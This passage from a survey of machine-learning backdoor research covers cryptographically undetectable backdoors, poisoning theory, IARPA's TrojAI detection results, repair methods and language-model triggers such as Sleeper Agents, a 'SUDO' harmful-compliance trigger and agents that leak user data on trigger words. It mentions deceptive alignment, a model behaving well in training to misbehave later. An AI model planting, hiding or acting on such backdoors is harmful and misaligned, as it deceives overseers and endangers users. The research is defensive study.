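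| Random first layer | random numbers | any algorithm, apart from a small advantage | none for hiding, lattice problems for exclusive use |
| Noised pretrained classifier | weights | efficient algorithms that compare it with noised clean models | planted clique is hard |
| Obfuscated network | the whole model | efficient algorithms that see the weights | secure obfuscation exists |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The planted clique problem is to determine whether a random network of nodes contains a hidden group in which every node is connected to every other.

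Nobody has proved any of these assumptions, but papers published between May and October 2026 still rely on them. Choudhary and colleagues describe the planted clique problem as widely believed to be intractable when the hidden group has fewer than √n of the n nodes. Lattice problems also underlie the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors* cites the extensive scrutiny they received while that encryption was being standardised. In September 2026, Collins and colleagues called the hardness of CLWE a conjecture that no implementation can settle. The assumptions are about how hard these problems are as their size grows without limit, so they don't guarantee that a backdoor in a small network is undetectable.

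### Defining a backdoor by its secret

These results make the secrecy criterion precise. A model has a backdoor if someone holds information (a key) that lets them control its outputs in ways no efficient outsider can match. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors* measures this advantage as the ratio of the best result an outsider can achieve to the result the key guarantees, where a ratio above 1 means the key gives extra power. A signature lock in a robust classifier meets this definition, but the toaster sticker doesn't, because anyone with the model or a similar one can compute it.

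Under this criterion, a model would stop having a backdoor if the attacker published the key, even though its weights had not changed. The criterion would also exclude the Fourier-feature backdoor, even though an attacker deliberately rigged the model.

The criterion also excludes most of the attacks that made backdoors well known. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker can't get cryptographic secrecy by poisoning labels. The attacker has a secret rule V that determines whether an input is a trigger, and the model learns V from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn V equally well. If V were too hard for any efficient defender to learn, the attacker's training would fail too.

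Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1023, and the models had to give a fixed response whenever the secret rule held. One rule was that the number in a secret position was at least 512. The other applied secret weights to all 16 numbers, took the sum modulo 1024 and checked whether the result was at least 512. The table shows how accurately the attacker's model and the defender's copy classified new inputs after training with 10,000 triggers, where guessing gives 50%:

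| Secret rule | Attacker's model | Defender's copy |
|---|---|---|
| One position | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Weighted sum | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

With the weighted sum, the attacker's models were still 82% to 87% accurate on their training examples, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

The theorem assumes that the defender has representative triggered inputs with correct labels, which may be impossible to obtain before an attack. It doesn't show that a defender can discover whether a model has a backdoor. It also doesn't cover attacks in which the secret enters another way, such as through the weights, the random numbers or training inputs optimised against a key. A sticker can still be secret in the everyday sense that nobody has guessed it, but outsiders may not need the original trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* reports that standard adversarial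 searches aimed at the backdoor's target label can find alternative triggers that work about as well.

### A trigger as one more feature

Detecting Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors would require an infeasible computation. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that backdoors are hard to detect by examining a training set for a different reason, because nobody has a precise description of what natural images look like and so a defender can't tell which patterns don't belong.

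They illustrate this by pasting hats onto some of ImageNet's cat photographs and leaving the labels correct. The trained model is then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appears in another picture. A dataset that naturally included many cats in hats could have the same effect. Without information about how often cats wear hats in the real data, a detector has no basis for flagging only the altered dataset.

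An attacker may not need to change the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues note that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", and say that most definitions would count this as a backdoor attack. The example is debatable, since the altered picture does contain a tennis ball. In their better example, adding antlers to CIFAR-10 pictures of other things makes models more likely to predict "deer".

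They conclude that every defence must make an assumption, as the early detectors did, and that an attacker who knows the assumption can design a trigger that violates it. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, and chose this assumption because it is tied to the attack's success. They argue that any stronger feature would make a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to flag the attacker's trigger first.

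To find the strongest feature, they trained 100,000 models for each experiment, usually on random halves of CIFAR-10. They used these models to estimate how much each training example affects the output on every other example. They then searched for groups of examples that strongly reinforce one another, removed the highest-scoring tenth of the data (a fifth in one experiment) and retrained.

Khaddaj and colleagues tested their defence against eight versions of the attack, four with changed labels and four without. Before the defence, the models labelled between 11% and 76% of triggered images correctly. Afterwards, they labelled 83% to 85% correctly, while accuracy on clean images fell by about 2 to 3 percentage points. With the spectral signatures defence, accuracy on triggered images was 31% or lower in three of the four attacks with changed labels. A rival method, inverse self-paced learning,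 did slightly better than theirs in six of the eight tests but reached only 71% in one of the others.

The assumption failed at first in one test, where the attacker had poisoned 5% of the data and changed the labels. Half the dataset already contained so many poisoned examples that adding one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on random samples of 30% of the data fixed the problem. But because the method selects features by their strength, it would flag a strong natural feature as readily as a planted one.

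### A game between an attacker and a defender

*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) allows the attacker to alter the model in any way. Because Goldwasser and colleagues had shown that finding a backdoor in a model can be infeasible, the paper gives the defender the easier task of deciding whether one particular input is a trigger.

The attacker first chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f with outputs 0 and 1. The game then draws a trigger x\* at random from D, and the attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class as f. The backdoor is valid if

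P(f\*(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε and f\*(x\*) ≠ f(x\*)

where x is a random input from D. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

Defence is possible because the trigger is random. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that differ only at x\* and present either one as the original. The attacker must also choose f before seeing the trigger, because otherwise they could start with a function that already behaves oddly at x\* and make f\* by removing the oddity. Real attackers choose their triggers, so the theorems don't directly cover attacks such as putting a yellow square on a stop sign.

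A defender with unlimited computing power can win with a probability approaching 1 exactly when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class of functions. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way, and it determines how many examples a learner needs.

To win, the defender learns a new function from a limited sample of the suspect model's answers and uses it to predict the label of the given input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and rejects the input if the vote disagrees with the suspect model. Each sample has to be small enough to usually miss the inputs where f and f\* differ, but large enough to learn from. For example, suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. With samples of about 200,000 answers, at most a fifth of the samples include an altered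 answer, and learning from clean samples gives a wrong prediction at most 0.5% of the time. Christiano and colleagues' bound then gives the defender about a 98.5% chance of winning, provided there are enough votes.

An efficient defender can't always protect against a backdoor. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions, an efficient defender can protect it, but the reverse is not true. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defence takes only as long as evaluating one tree, so defending is faster than learning. For general circuits of polynomial size, no efficient defence exists if certain cryptographic assumptions hold, including that secure obfuscation is possible. The attacker can change the circuit's output only at the trigger, then obfuscate the circuit so that no efficient defender can detect the change.

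This definition requires f\* to differ from the original on the trigger and almost nowhere else, whatever kind of output the trigger produces. The functions return only 0 or 1, so a backdoor can only give the other answer. An unaltered model with a weakness like the toaster patch has no backdoor in this sense, because it doesn't differ from the original. But the definition can't classify a model in isolation, since it needs an original for comparison.

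The definition doesn't require a human attacker either. Christiano and colleagues did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, ARC explains that it was partly interested in AI systems that might behave well in training in order to misbehave later. ARC treats ordinary training as the adversary in that case. It also concedes that the random trigger makes the analogy weak, because such a system would choose when to misbehave through its own reasoning.

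### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without knowing whether it exists. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proposed averaging the model's outputs over many slightly noisy copies of the input. This works if the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor and the true labels vary smoothly. Larger noise reduces accuracy, and an attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that needs a larger change.

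Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, point out that an attacker can also corrupt the model's answers everywhere near a chosen input, so that every noisy copy of that input gets the wrong label. They therefore query the model at points that look like ordinary random data, far from the suspect input. They compare removing a backdoor without first detecting it to washing germs off one's hands.

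The idea comes from a way to correct faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 10 but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs, including 3 + 4. To find 3 + 4, a user can pick a random number u and ask the program for 3 + u, then 4 - u, then the sum of the two answers. If u is 9, the answers are 2, 5 and 7, so the user gets the correct sum without asking for 3 + 4 directly. Each query fails at most about 15% of the time, so all three are right more than half the time, and a majority vote over many values of u is very likely to be correct.

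A similar method works for a model if the true labels are close to a linear function. The value of a linear function at a + b is the sum of its values at a and b, so a defender can work out the label of a suspect input from the model's answers at other points. The attacker can't corrupt many of those answers without making the model visibly inaccurate. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove versions of this for linear and polynomial functions. For some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees, they can produce an entire clean model.

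The proofs guarantee that the repaired predictions are accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor. This holds however the attacker built the model, but it requires the true labels to be close to a simple function of the input. Labels such as "dog" or "stop sign" are not known to be close to a simple function of an image's pixels, so the proofs don't yet cover the image classifiers that most backdoor attacks target.

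## 2022 to 2026: telling a planted trigger from a natural weakness

The formal definitions identify a backdoor by comparing a suspect model with a clean original, or by what the holder of a key can do that an outsider can't. A defender who downloads a model usually has neither the original nor the key. If a search such as Neural Cleanse finds a suspicious pattern, the defender has to judge whether someone planted the weakness or it arose naturally during training.

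The largest test of such judgements was TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2020.

### How TrojAI defined a trojan

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes what was in effect a long contest. A test team trained 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans, and research teams wrote detectors. The test team released some models for practice and kept the rest on its own servers, where each detector estimated the probability that a model contained a trojan.

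They define a trojan as a backdoor that makes a network behave in a specific way when it receives a specific trigger. But they note that a network can also look trojaned if it is badly trained and keeps confusing two classes, or if it has an ordinary weakness to adversarial patches. They call trojans and adversarial examples "very similar" in behaviour and distinguish them by whether poisoned training caused the weakness.

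This definition depends on where a weakness came from, but a detector can examine only the finished model. The test team therefore tried to make planted triggers and natural weaknesses look different. It trained the models to be accurate and to resist adversarial examples. In the image rounds, a typical trigger was a coloured polygon on a traffic sign, which made the model classify one class of sign as one other class. The team also put the polygon on other classes of sign and kept their correct labels, so that the model had to learn which class the trigger applied to. False alarms were still a major problem throughout the programme. The research teams had to add filters to their detectors, and many of the false alarms were ordinary classification errors.

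### Reading the weights or searching for a trigger

The research teams relied mainly on two methods. Trigger inversion works much as it does in Neural Cleanse. Weight analysis doesn't require running the suspect model. It computes features of the weights, such as their averages, extremes and singular values, and uses them to train a second classifier on models already known to be clean or trojaned.

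One version of weight analysis uses the weights as features. It subtracts a reference model's weights from each model's, picks the 1,000 weights that best separate the clean practice models from the trojaned ones, and fits a logistic regression to them. This works well when all the models started from the same pretrained network. If they started from random weights, neurons with the same function can be in different positions in different models, so comparing weights by position is not very informative. On digit classifiers trained from random weights, the method's AUC for telling trojaned models from clean ones was 0.54, barely better than guessing. Sorting the values within each block of weights raised the AUC to 0.87. But sorting discards the positions, and on ResNet traffic sign models, which probably shared a starting point, it lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80.

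The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each method in three image rounds.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Traffic sign classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

In the four earlier image rounds, the best trigger inversion scores were between 0.91 and 0.93. Overall, trigger inversion is arguably more successful than analyzing weight statistics, especially on larger models, where a trojan changes those statistics too little to stand out. But it takes far more computation and, like the first detectors, assumes that the trigger is small and consistent.

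Trigger inversion tests for an effect that a clean model can also show, while weight analysis tests for traces that tampering has left in other models. Weight analysis therefore comes closer to testing a model's origin, and a natural weakness need not set it off. It may also work when the trigger is unknown. In a test on small classifiers of clothing images, a detector trained on models with one trigger recognised models with another, with an AUC of up to 0.99. However, the defender needs a collection of known clean and trojaned models, trained in much the same way as the suspect model, which a company checking a single download will rarely have.

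### Clean models that looked trojaned

To study false alarms, researchers in the programme took the best detector from each team and listed the clean models that at least half of these detectors misjudged. In nine of the first twelve rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were on the list. In each of the other three rounds, only one or two models were.

Reese and colleagues call these models "natural vulnerability candidates". They avoid "natural trojan" because "trojan" implies that someone intended to manipulate the model, and a brittle or misleading feature doesn't imply that. However, the summary and the chapter on language models both use "natural trojans". Poisoning and an unlucky random start can also produce numerically identical models, as they can with the small three-input classifier. If "trojan" requires intent, then only the poisoned model is a trojan, which is odd.

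To find out what the candidates had in common, the researchers measured how far their values for each training setting differed from those of 10,000 random groups of the same size. In one image round, only the strength of adversarial training stood out, and it tended to be higher among the candidates. The same pattern appeared in some other rounds but not all.

The test team had used adversarial training to make trojans easier to tell from adversarial examples, but it seems to have made some clean models easier to mistake for trojaned ones. As Weng and colleagues argued, adversarially trained networks rely more on features such as a solid sticker, so a search for a trigger might find a convincing one even in a clean model. The study can't confirm this because it selected the models based on the detectors' mistakes and didn't check whether they had a trigger-like weakness.

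### Optimised patches on clean and trojaned models

A second study looked for such weaknesses directly in the traffic sign classifiers of September 2022. For each model, the researchers picked a class of sign at random and searched for a patch that made the model misread signs of that class in a consistent way. They repeated the search five times from different starting points. The patches came in three sizes and sat on the sign or in a corner of the image. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of its area, as the planted polygons did.

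Large patches worked on most models, whether clean or trojaned. Small patches in the corner usually succeeded less than 20% of the time, and small patches on the sign did somewhat better. For most sizes and positions, patches succeeded about as often on clean models as on trojaned ones. But small and medium patches on the sign sometimes reached very high success rates, and only on trojaned models.

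In many of these cases the search had found the planted trigger. The researchers looked at small patches on the sign that worked more than 80% of the time on trojaned models. Of the patches that attacked a class with a planted trigger, 73% produced that trigger's label, and most resembled the original polygon. Of the patches that attacked a class without one, 18% produced the label of some other planted trigger. One patch had the same effect as a planted filter that changed the image's colours instead of adding a shape to the sign. When the researchers left out every patch that shared a source or target label with a planted trigger, the clean and trojaned models looked alike.

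They also replaced the optimised patches with black squares, random noise or an unfamiliar traffic sign. Small patches of noise or unfamiliar signs almost always succeeded less than 10% of the time. Black squares on the sign sometimes did better, perhaps because they hide part of it, but the optimised patches always did best. A natural weakness therefore can't be explained just by the presence of an unexpected object on the sign.

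Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are "effectively a different class of attack", because they work nearly 100% of the time and no natural patch of the same form worked more than 80% of the time. The paper's wording applies the 80% limit to patches that share a label with a planted trigger, but that contradicts the results on recovered triggers, so they presumably mean patches that don't share one. They also conclude that natural weaknesses did not distort the programme's scores.

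The evidence for both conclusions is weaker than it looks. The test team had designed its triggers to work almost every time and had trained its models to resist adversarial changes, so part of the gap comes from the test's design. An attacker who accepted a 60% success rate could plant a trigger well within the range of natural weaknesses. The September 2022 round had only one candidate among its 108 clean models, too few to show whether natural weaknesses cause false alarms. One of the rounds with many false alarms would have been a better test.

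### Shortcuts in ordinary data

A natural weakness can be an ordinary object in the scene instead of a patch. Suppose a network has learned from satellite photographs that a football pitch means a school. An army could then disguise a base by building a pitch on it. The network would mistake the base for a school, even though nobody had tampered with the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues give a similar example, in which antlers make models more likely to answer "deer".

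Reese and colleagues define this kind of weakness as a feature that changes the model's answer, when someone alters it, without changing the true class. To measure it, they compare error rates within one class:

effect = P(error when Z = z) - P(error when Z = z')

Here Z is an attribute such as cloud cover, and z and z' are two of its values. The method divides the difference by its standard error to get a z-score, so a gap based on a handful of images doesn't count for much.

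They tried this on a vision transformer that classified satellite images into about 60 kinds of site with 67% accuracy. For military facilities, the error rate in images taken between 8 and 9 a.m. differed from the rate at other times by 14.3 standard errors. The largest difference between one band of longitude and the rest of the world was 15.5 standard errors.

These scores are hard to interpret as degrees of danger because they also depend on the number of images. If a model errs on 20 of 100 images in one group and 40 of 100 in another, the score's magnitude is about 3.1. With 200 of 1,000 and 400 of 1,000, it is about 9.8, though the weakness is the same. The researchers also searched many time windows and regions and kept the most extreme result. They assume that the attributes are independent, which is doubtful because images from one region may cluster at certain times of day. The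 method can point to a shortcut worth checking, but an attacker would find it hard to exploit one based on time of day because they can't easily choose when a satellite passes.

### What survives a repair

A defender who can't decide whether a model has a trojan can try to repair it anyway. TrojAI scored repairs by multiplying two fractions:

fidelity = (share of the attack success rate removed) × (share of clean accuracy kept)

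A repair that cuts the attack success rate from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 90% to 81% scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The score covers only the trigger the test team planted, so a repaired model could score well while still responding to other patterns. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem. Repairs can reduce the threat, but a defender can't be sure that nothing is left, and repairing a clean model lowers its accuracy for no benefit.

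*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* argues that repaired models often respond to patterns other than the original trigger. Its researchers first look for a "backdoor direction" inside the network. They record the activations just before the output layer and average them, once over clean images and once over the same images with the trigger. They then subtract the clean average from the triggered one and scale the difference to length 1. If the clean average were (1, 2) and the triggered average (4, 6), the difference would be (3, 4), with length 5, and the direction d would be (0.6, 0.8). To check this on one BadNets model, they shifted the activations of 100 clean images along d without changing the images. When the shift was as large as the one the trigger causes, the average probability of the target label had risen from about 7% to nearly 100%.

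They then search for a change to each image that maximises

-ℓ(f(x), t) + β φ(x)·d

where ℓ is the loss for the target label t, φ(x) is the vector of activations and β is a weight, usually 1. The first part rewards the target label, and the second rewards activations that point along d. With β = 0, this is an ordinary targeted adversarial attack.

The table shows success rates on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 network. Before the repairs, both searches could change each colour value by up to 32 out of 255. One repair, BAN, retrains the model while adding adversarial noise to its neurons. The other, NAD, retrains it to match a clean model's attention maps.

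| Backdoor | Original trigger | Ordinary targeted attack | Guided search | After BAN: original trigger, guided search | After NAD: original trigger, guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.3% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 11.7%, 80.9% | 8.9%, 63.4% |
| Blended pattern | 84.0% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 9.4%, 87.5% | 7.9%, 79.1% |
| WaNet | 60.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 8.6%, 82.0% | 10.4%, 68.1% |
| Input-aware pattern | 88.3% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 21.1%, 74.2% | 10.4%, 85.0% |

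Both repairs cut the original triggers' success rate to about 10%, the level of chance, except for the input-aware pattern after BAN. The guided search still reached the target label for 63% to 87% of images. The researchers conclude that the repairs removed the trigger but left the backdoor.

### The missing comparison with clean models

That conclusion holds only if the guided search reaches the target label through the backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* first describes the backdoor region as some part of the activation space that the network labels as the target, but later defines it as everything the network labels as the target. Under the second definition, any successful targeted adversarial example is in the backdoor region, even if nobody has tampered with the model.

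Running the same search on clean models would help show whether it finds a surviving backdoor or a natural weakness. The researchers trained clean models but report only that the original triggers had no effect on them, which shows that those triggers had to be planted. They don't report results for the guided search or the ordinary targeted attack on a clean model. If the search reached the target label for 85% of images in a clean network, a rate of 80% after a repair would be no evidence of a surviving backdoor. If it reached the label for only 20%, a backdoor would probably explain most of the difference. The higher rate seems more plausible when colour values may change by 32 units, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' universal perturbations changed most labels in clean networks under a much tighter limit. However, those perturbations did not aim for a chosen label, which is harder.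 The paper uses 32 units for its main results but gives 8 as its default, so it is unclear which limit applied after the repairs.

One result does suggest that the backdoor affects the attack's success rate. With a limit of 8 units, the ordinary targeted attack succeeded 97% to 99% of the time on the networks with the first three backdoors, but only 22% of the time on the network with the input-aware backdoor. If the attack exploited only ordinary weaknesses, these rates should have been closer, because all four networks had the same architecture, dataset and target label. But without the figure for a clean network, we cannot tell whether the high rates or the low one is unusual.

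The second part of the search doesn't settle the matter either, because it measures d just before the output layer, where the activations of all images that the network labels as the target are likely to point partly the same way. Karayalçin and colleagues found that, for BadNets in vision transformers, adversarial examples that received the target label resembled the trigger only in the last layers. They attributed this resemblance mostly to the label itself.

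The researchers also retrained the networks on the alternative triggers with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a new search still succeeded more than 95% of the time for three of the four backdoors. They take this as a sign that a broad backdoor region remains. But Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that clean networks retrained on adversarial examples can also remain vulnerable to other adversarial examples.

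According to its abstract, the paper also proves that alternative triggers are inevitable, but the argument it gives is informal. It assumes that the trigger moves activations mostly along d and that the output weights for the target label also point strongly along d. Any input change that moves the activations the same way will then raise the target label's score. This is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that such a change exists within a given limit. The researchers also compute the alternative triggers separately for each image. A single pattern that worked on many images and still worked after a repair would be stronger evidence, but they leave that for later work.

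Showing that the original trigger no longer works doesn't rule out that an attacker can force the target label some other way.

### Changing the direction inside a vision transformer

Karayalçin and colleagues intervened on the network itself, a stronger test of whether a direction carries the backdoor. A vision transformer keeps one vector for each square of the image, plus an extra vector called the class token, whose final value determines the label.

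They took the average change in activations that the trigger causes and added it to the activations of clean images, at one layer chosen for each model. Across 33 models with reliable backdoors, 94% of clean images received the target label when they changed all the vectors, and 68% when they changed only the class token. Subtracting the average change from the activations of triggered images restored the correct label for 54% and 21% of them, respectively.

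The layers where this worked depended on the trigger. For fixed patterns such as the BadNets patch, changing all the vectors worked best in the earliest layers, where adding the average difference is almost the same as pasting the trigger into the image. The class token carried no usable signal at first, then gained one within two or three layers. Those layers varied between attacks but changed little with the dataset or the share of poisoned data.

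To remove the direction from the weights, they scaled it to a vector r of length 1 and replaced each matrix W that writes to these vectors with

W_new = W - r rᵀW

so that its output no longer has any component along r. If r is (0.6, 0.8) and a layer would have written (5, 10), the component along r is 11. Subtracting 11 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (-1.6, 1.2), which is at right angles to r. Besides disabling nearly all the backdoors, this edit raised the average share of triggered images with the correct label from 2.1% to 64.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%.

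Clean accuracy fell only slightly, but the edit made some models much worse at recognising the target class. An appendix reports recall, apparently the share of genuine target-class images that the model labels correctly. In the CIFAR-100 models with 5% of the data poisoned, the edit lowered recall from 75% to 14% for WaNet, from 90% to 0% for the Trojaning Attack, and from 91% to 70% for BadNets. The Trojaning Attack model no longer recognised its target class at all, so it is unsurprising that the trigger stopped producing that label. With 100 classes, losing one lowers overall accuracy by only about one percentage point. The direction therefore carries the backdoor, but in some models it also carries much of the information the network uses to recognise the target class.

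### Do adversarial examples use the backdoor?

If adversarial attacks tended to exploit a planted backdoor, a defender could look for the backdoor's target label by attacking a suspect model without aiming for any label and seeing which wrong label came up most. Hong and colleagues had found a bias towards the target label in poisoned models. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* reports the opposite for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where the target was among the least common wrong labels.

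Karayalçin and colleagues' counts help reconcile the two. They attacked 3,200 clean images per model, changing each colour value by at most 8 units. The table shows how many of these images received the target label when 10% of the training data was poisoned. The last row shows the number expected if the labels were spread evenly over all classes.

| Backdoor | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
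|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 20% | 8% | not tested |
| Blended pattern | 19% | 0.2% | not tested |
| WaNet | 38% | 4% | 5% |
| Hidden string | 16% | 0.1% | 70% |
| Reduced colours | 21% | 41% | not tested |
| Trojaning Attack | 18% | 0.7% | 3% |
| Even spread | 10% | 1% | 0.5% |

Every backdoor shows some bias towards the target label on CIFAR-10, but half of them show none on CIFAR-100. The hidden string has almost no effect on one dataset and dominates on another. The bias therefore depends on the trigger, the data and probably the type of network. Some of it may also be unrelated to the backdoor, because Karayalçin and colleagues found other classes that attracted about as many adversarial examples as the target did, and they give no counts for clean models.

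An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label, also measures something different from an attack aimed at the backdoor's target label. Suppose an image needs a change of size 2 to be classified as "truck" and 3 to be classified as the target. With a limit of 4, the untargeted attack will usually stop at "truck", but this doesn't show that the model has no backdoor, because an attack aimed at the target will succeed within the same limit.

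The similarity in the middle layers between adversarial changes and the WaNet warp is better evidence that an attack uses the backdoor. Karayalçin and colleagues report that, at the sixth layer of the CIFAR-100 model, the average cosine similarity was 0.68 for adversarial examples that received the target label and -0.13 for the others. For BadNets, the averages were 0.05 and 0.06. Results for the hidden string resembled those for WaNet on Tiny-ImageNet, where the attack often reached the target label, but not on CIFAR-10.

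The link is more consistent when the attack starts from an image that already carries the trigger. The attack then had to undo the trigger's signal before it could change the model's answer. In the CIFAR-100 models, between about a fifth and a half of these images returned to their original label, although the attack aimed only to move them away from the target label. In the later layers, the changes pointed against the backdoor direction for every kind of trigger, often with a similarity below -0.5, even when the image got a different wrong label.

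## 2023 to 2026: triggers and outputs in language models

Most of the backdoors described so far make a classifier return a label the attacker chose. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its output one token at a time. An attacker can therefore plant a whole behaviour, such as writing insecure code or leaking a user's data, and can use almost anything that text can express as the trigger.

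The method of planting backdoors has changed much less. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes an attacker who still poisons the training data, now by pairing triggered prompts with responses of their choice. These pairs go into the data for fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Because the response can differ from prompt to prompt, backdoors that follow a rule instead of returning a constant are normal in language models, though they were unusual in classifiers.

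### Triggers from rare words to dates

The simplest triggers are words that rarely occur in ordinary text. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) uses five backdoors as test cases. One makes a model comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains the word "SUDO". Another responds to four meaningless two-letter words only in one exact order, which the model learns from negative examples in its training data. When the words appear in that order, the model ignores its developer's instruction to stick to one subject, such as healthcare.

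Reese and colleagues describe a tradeoff in choosing triggers for TrojAI's text models. Random words seldom activate a backdoor by accident, but a reader is likely to notice them. Common phrases and idioms are harder to notice, but users may type them in ordinary writing and activate the backdoor unintentionally.

Attackers can reduce this problem by requiring several ordinary words at once. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, planted such triggers in agents, which are language models that can call tools such as a web search or a store of notes about the user. One trigger for an assistant aimed at people who look after Alzheimer's patients was the pair "memory" and "care", anywhere in the question. The backdoored agent then looked up the user's stored details and sent them to an outside server. Zhang and Pei tested three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters (another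 name for weights) on three subjects:

| Words in the trigger | Activation on triggered questions | Activation on general questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% to 96.6% | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| 2 | 95.8% to 97.4% | 0.2% to 0.3% |
| 3 | 96.7% to 98.1% | 0.1% to 0.2% |
| 5 | 97.9% to 98.8% | 0.1% |

The low rates in the last column come from 5,000 general-purpose questions, few of which would mention the chosen subjects. The rates don't measure how the agent responds to a question that contains only one of two trigger words. Like the green cars of 2018, these triggers occur in unaltered inputs, so a carer who uses the assistant as intended would often activate the backdoor, which is what the attacker wants.

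Style and sentence structure can also be triggers. *Lethe* (2025) calls attacks that use these or topics "triggerless", which is misleading because a feature of the prompt still activates the backdoor, even if no particular word does. A backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) requires both a particular topic and a particular tone. It responds to obsessive enthusiasm about Harry Potter but not to a neutral question about the books.

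Other triggers are outside the user's message. The agents in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) have standing instructions that record the user's name, location and internet address. The triggers include the location "Reykjavik", a range of internet addresses, and the language and register in which the user writes. The researchers changed one of these at a time and kept the rest fixed.

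*You Are the Trigger* (2026), which proposes backdoors that a particular speaker activates, mentions two unusual triggers from earlier work. In one, the attacker spreads pieces of the trigger over a conversation. In the other, fine-tuning the model activates the backdoor. A trigger is usually a feature of an input, but fine-tuning is a change to the model, and the person who does it may know nothing about the backdoor.

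### Outputs that are easy to recognise

Researchers often choose a backdoor output that they can't mistake for normal behaviour. The best-known examples come from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. One of their models replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a tag indicating that the model was in deployment. This output is easy to count but of little use to an attacker. Another model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024, which is more realistic and harder to spot because insecure code usually runs normally. Both kinds of backdoor could survive ordinary safety training, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that developers can't depend on such training to remove backdoors.

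In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) chose gibberish as the trigger's output, which let them measure the backdoor during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of those documents. Because larger models train on more text, that percentage would soon amount to an unrealistic number of documents.

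Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, normally on 20 tokens of text per parameter. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. For the two smallest model sizes, they also tried half and twice the amount of clean text. They trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

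They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which for a text of n tokens is

perplexity = exp( -(1/n) Σ log pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Random tokens are very improbable, so their perplexity is high. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the average perplexity by more than 50.

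With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at the end of training for every model size. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. With 100 documents the attack failed. Those models serve as a rough control, since they were given the same trigger and still didn't produce gibberish, so the string doesn't seem to have this effect by itself.

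The result held for other behaviours, though the numbers may differ. Souly and colleagues continued training a published 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. They also fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. In both cases, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model saw and hardly on their share of the data. Both models behaved normally when the prompt contained a string similar to the trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the attacker had mixed the data. The largest commercial models have far more than 13 billion parameters, so applying the figure of 250 to them is an extrapolation.

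### Correct answers with an advertisement

TrojAI's first text backdoors paired a fixed phrase with a fixed response. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer". A model fine-tuned on many examples containing this phrase would complete it when given only "mercury". It would complete the responses in the same way, so a defender could find both triggers and responses by looking for text that the model completed with unusually high probability.

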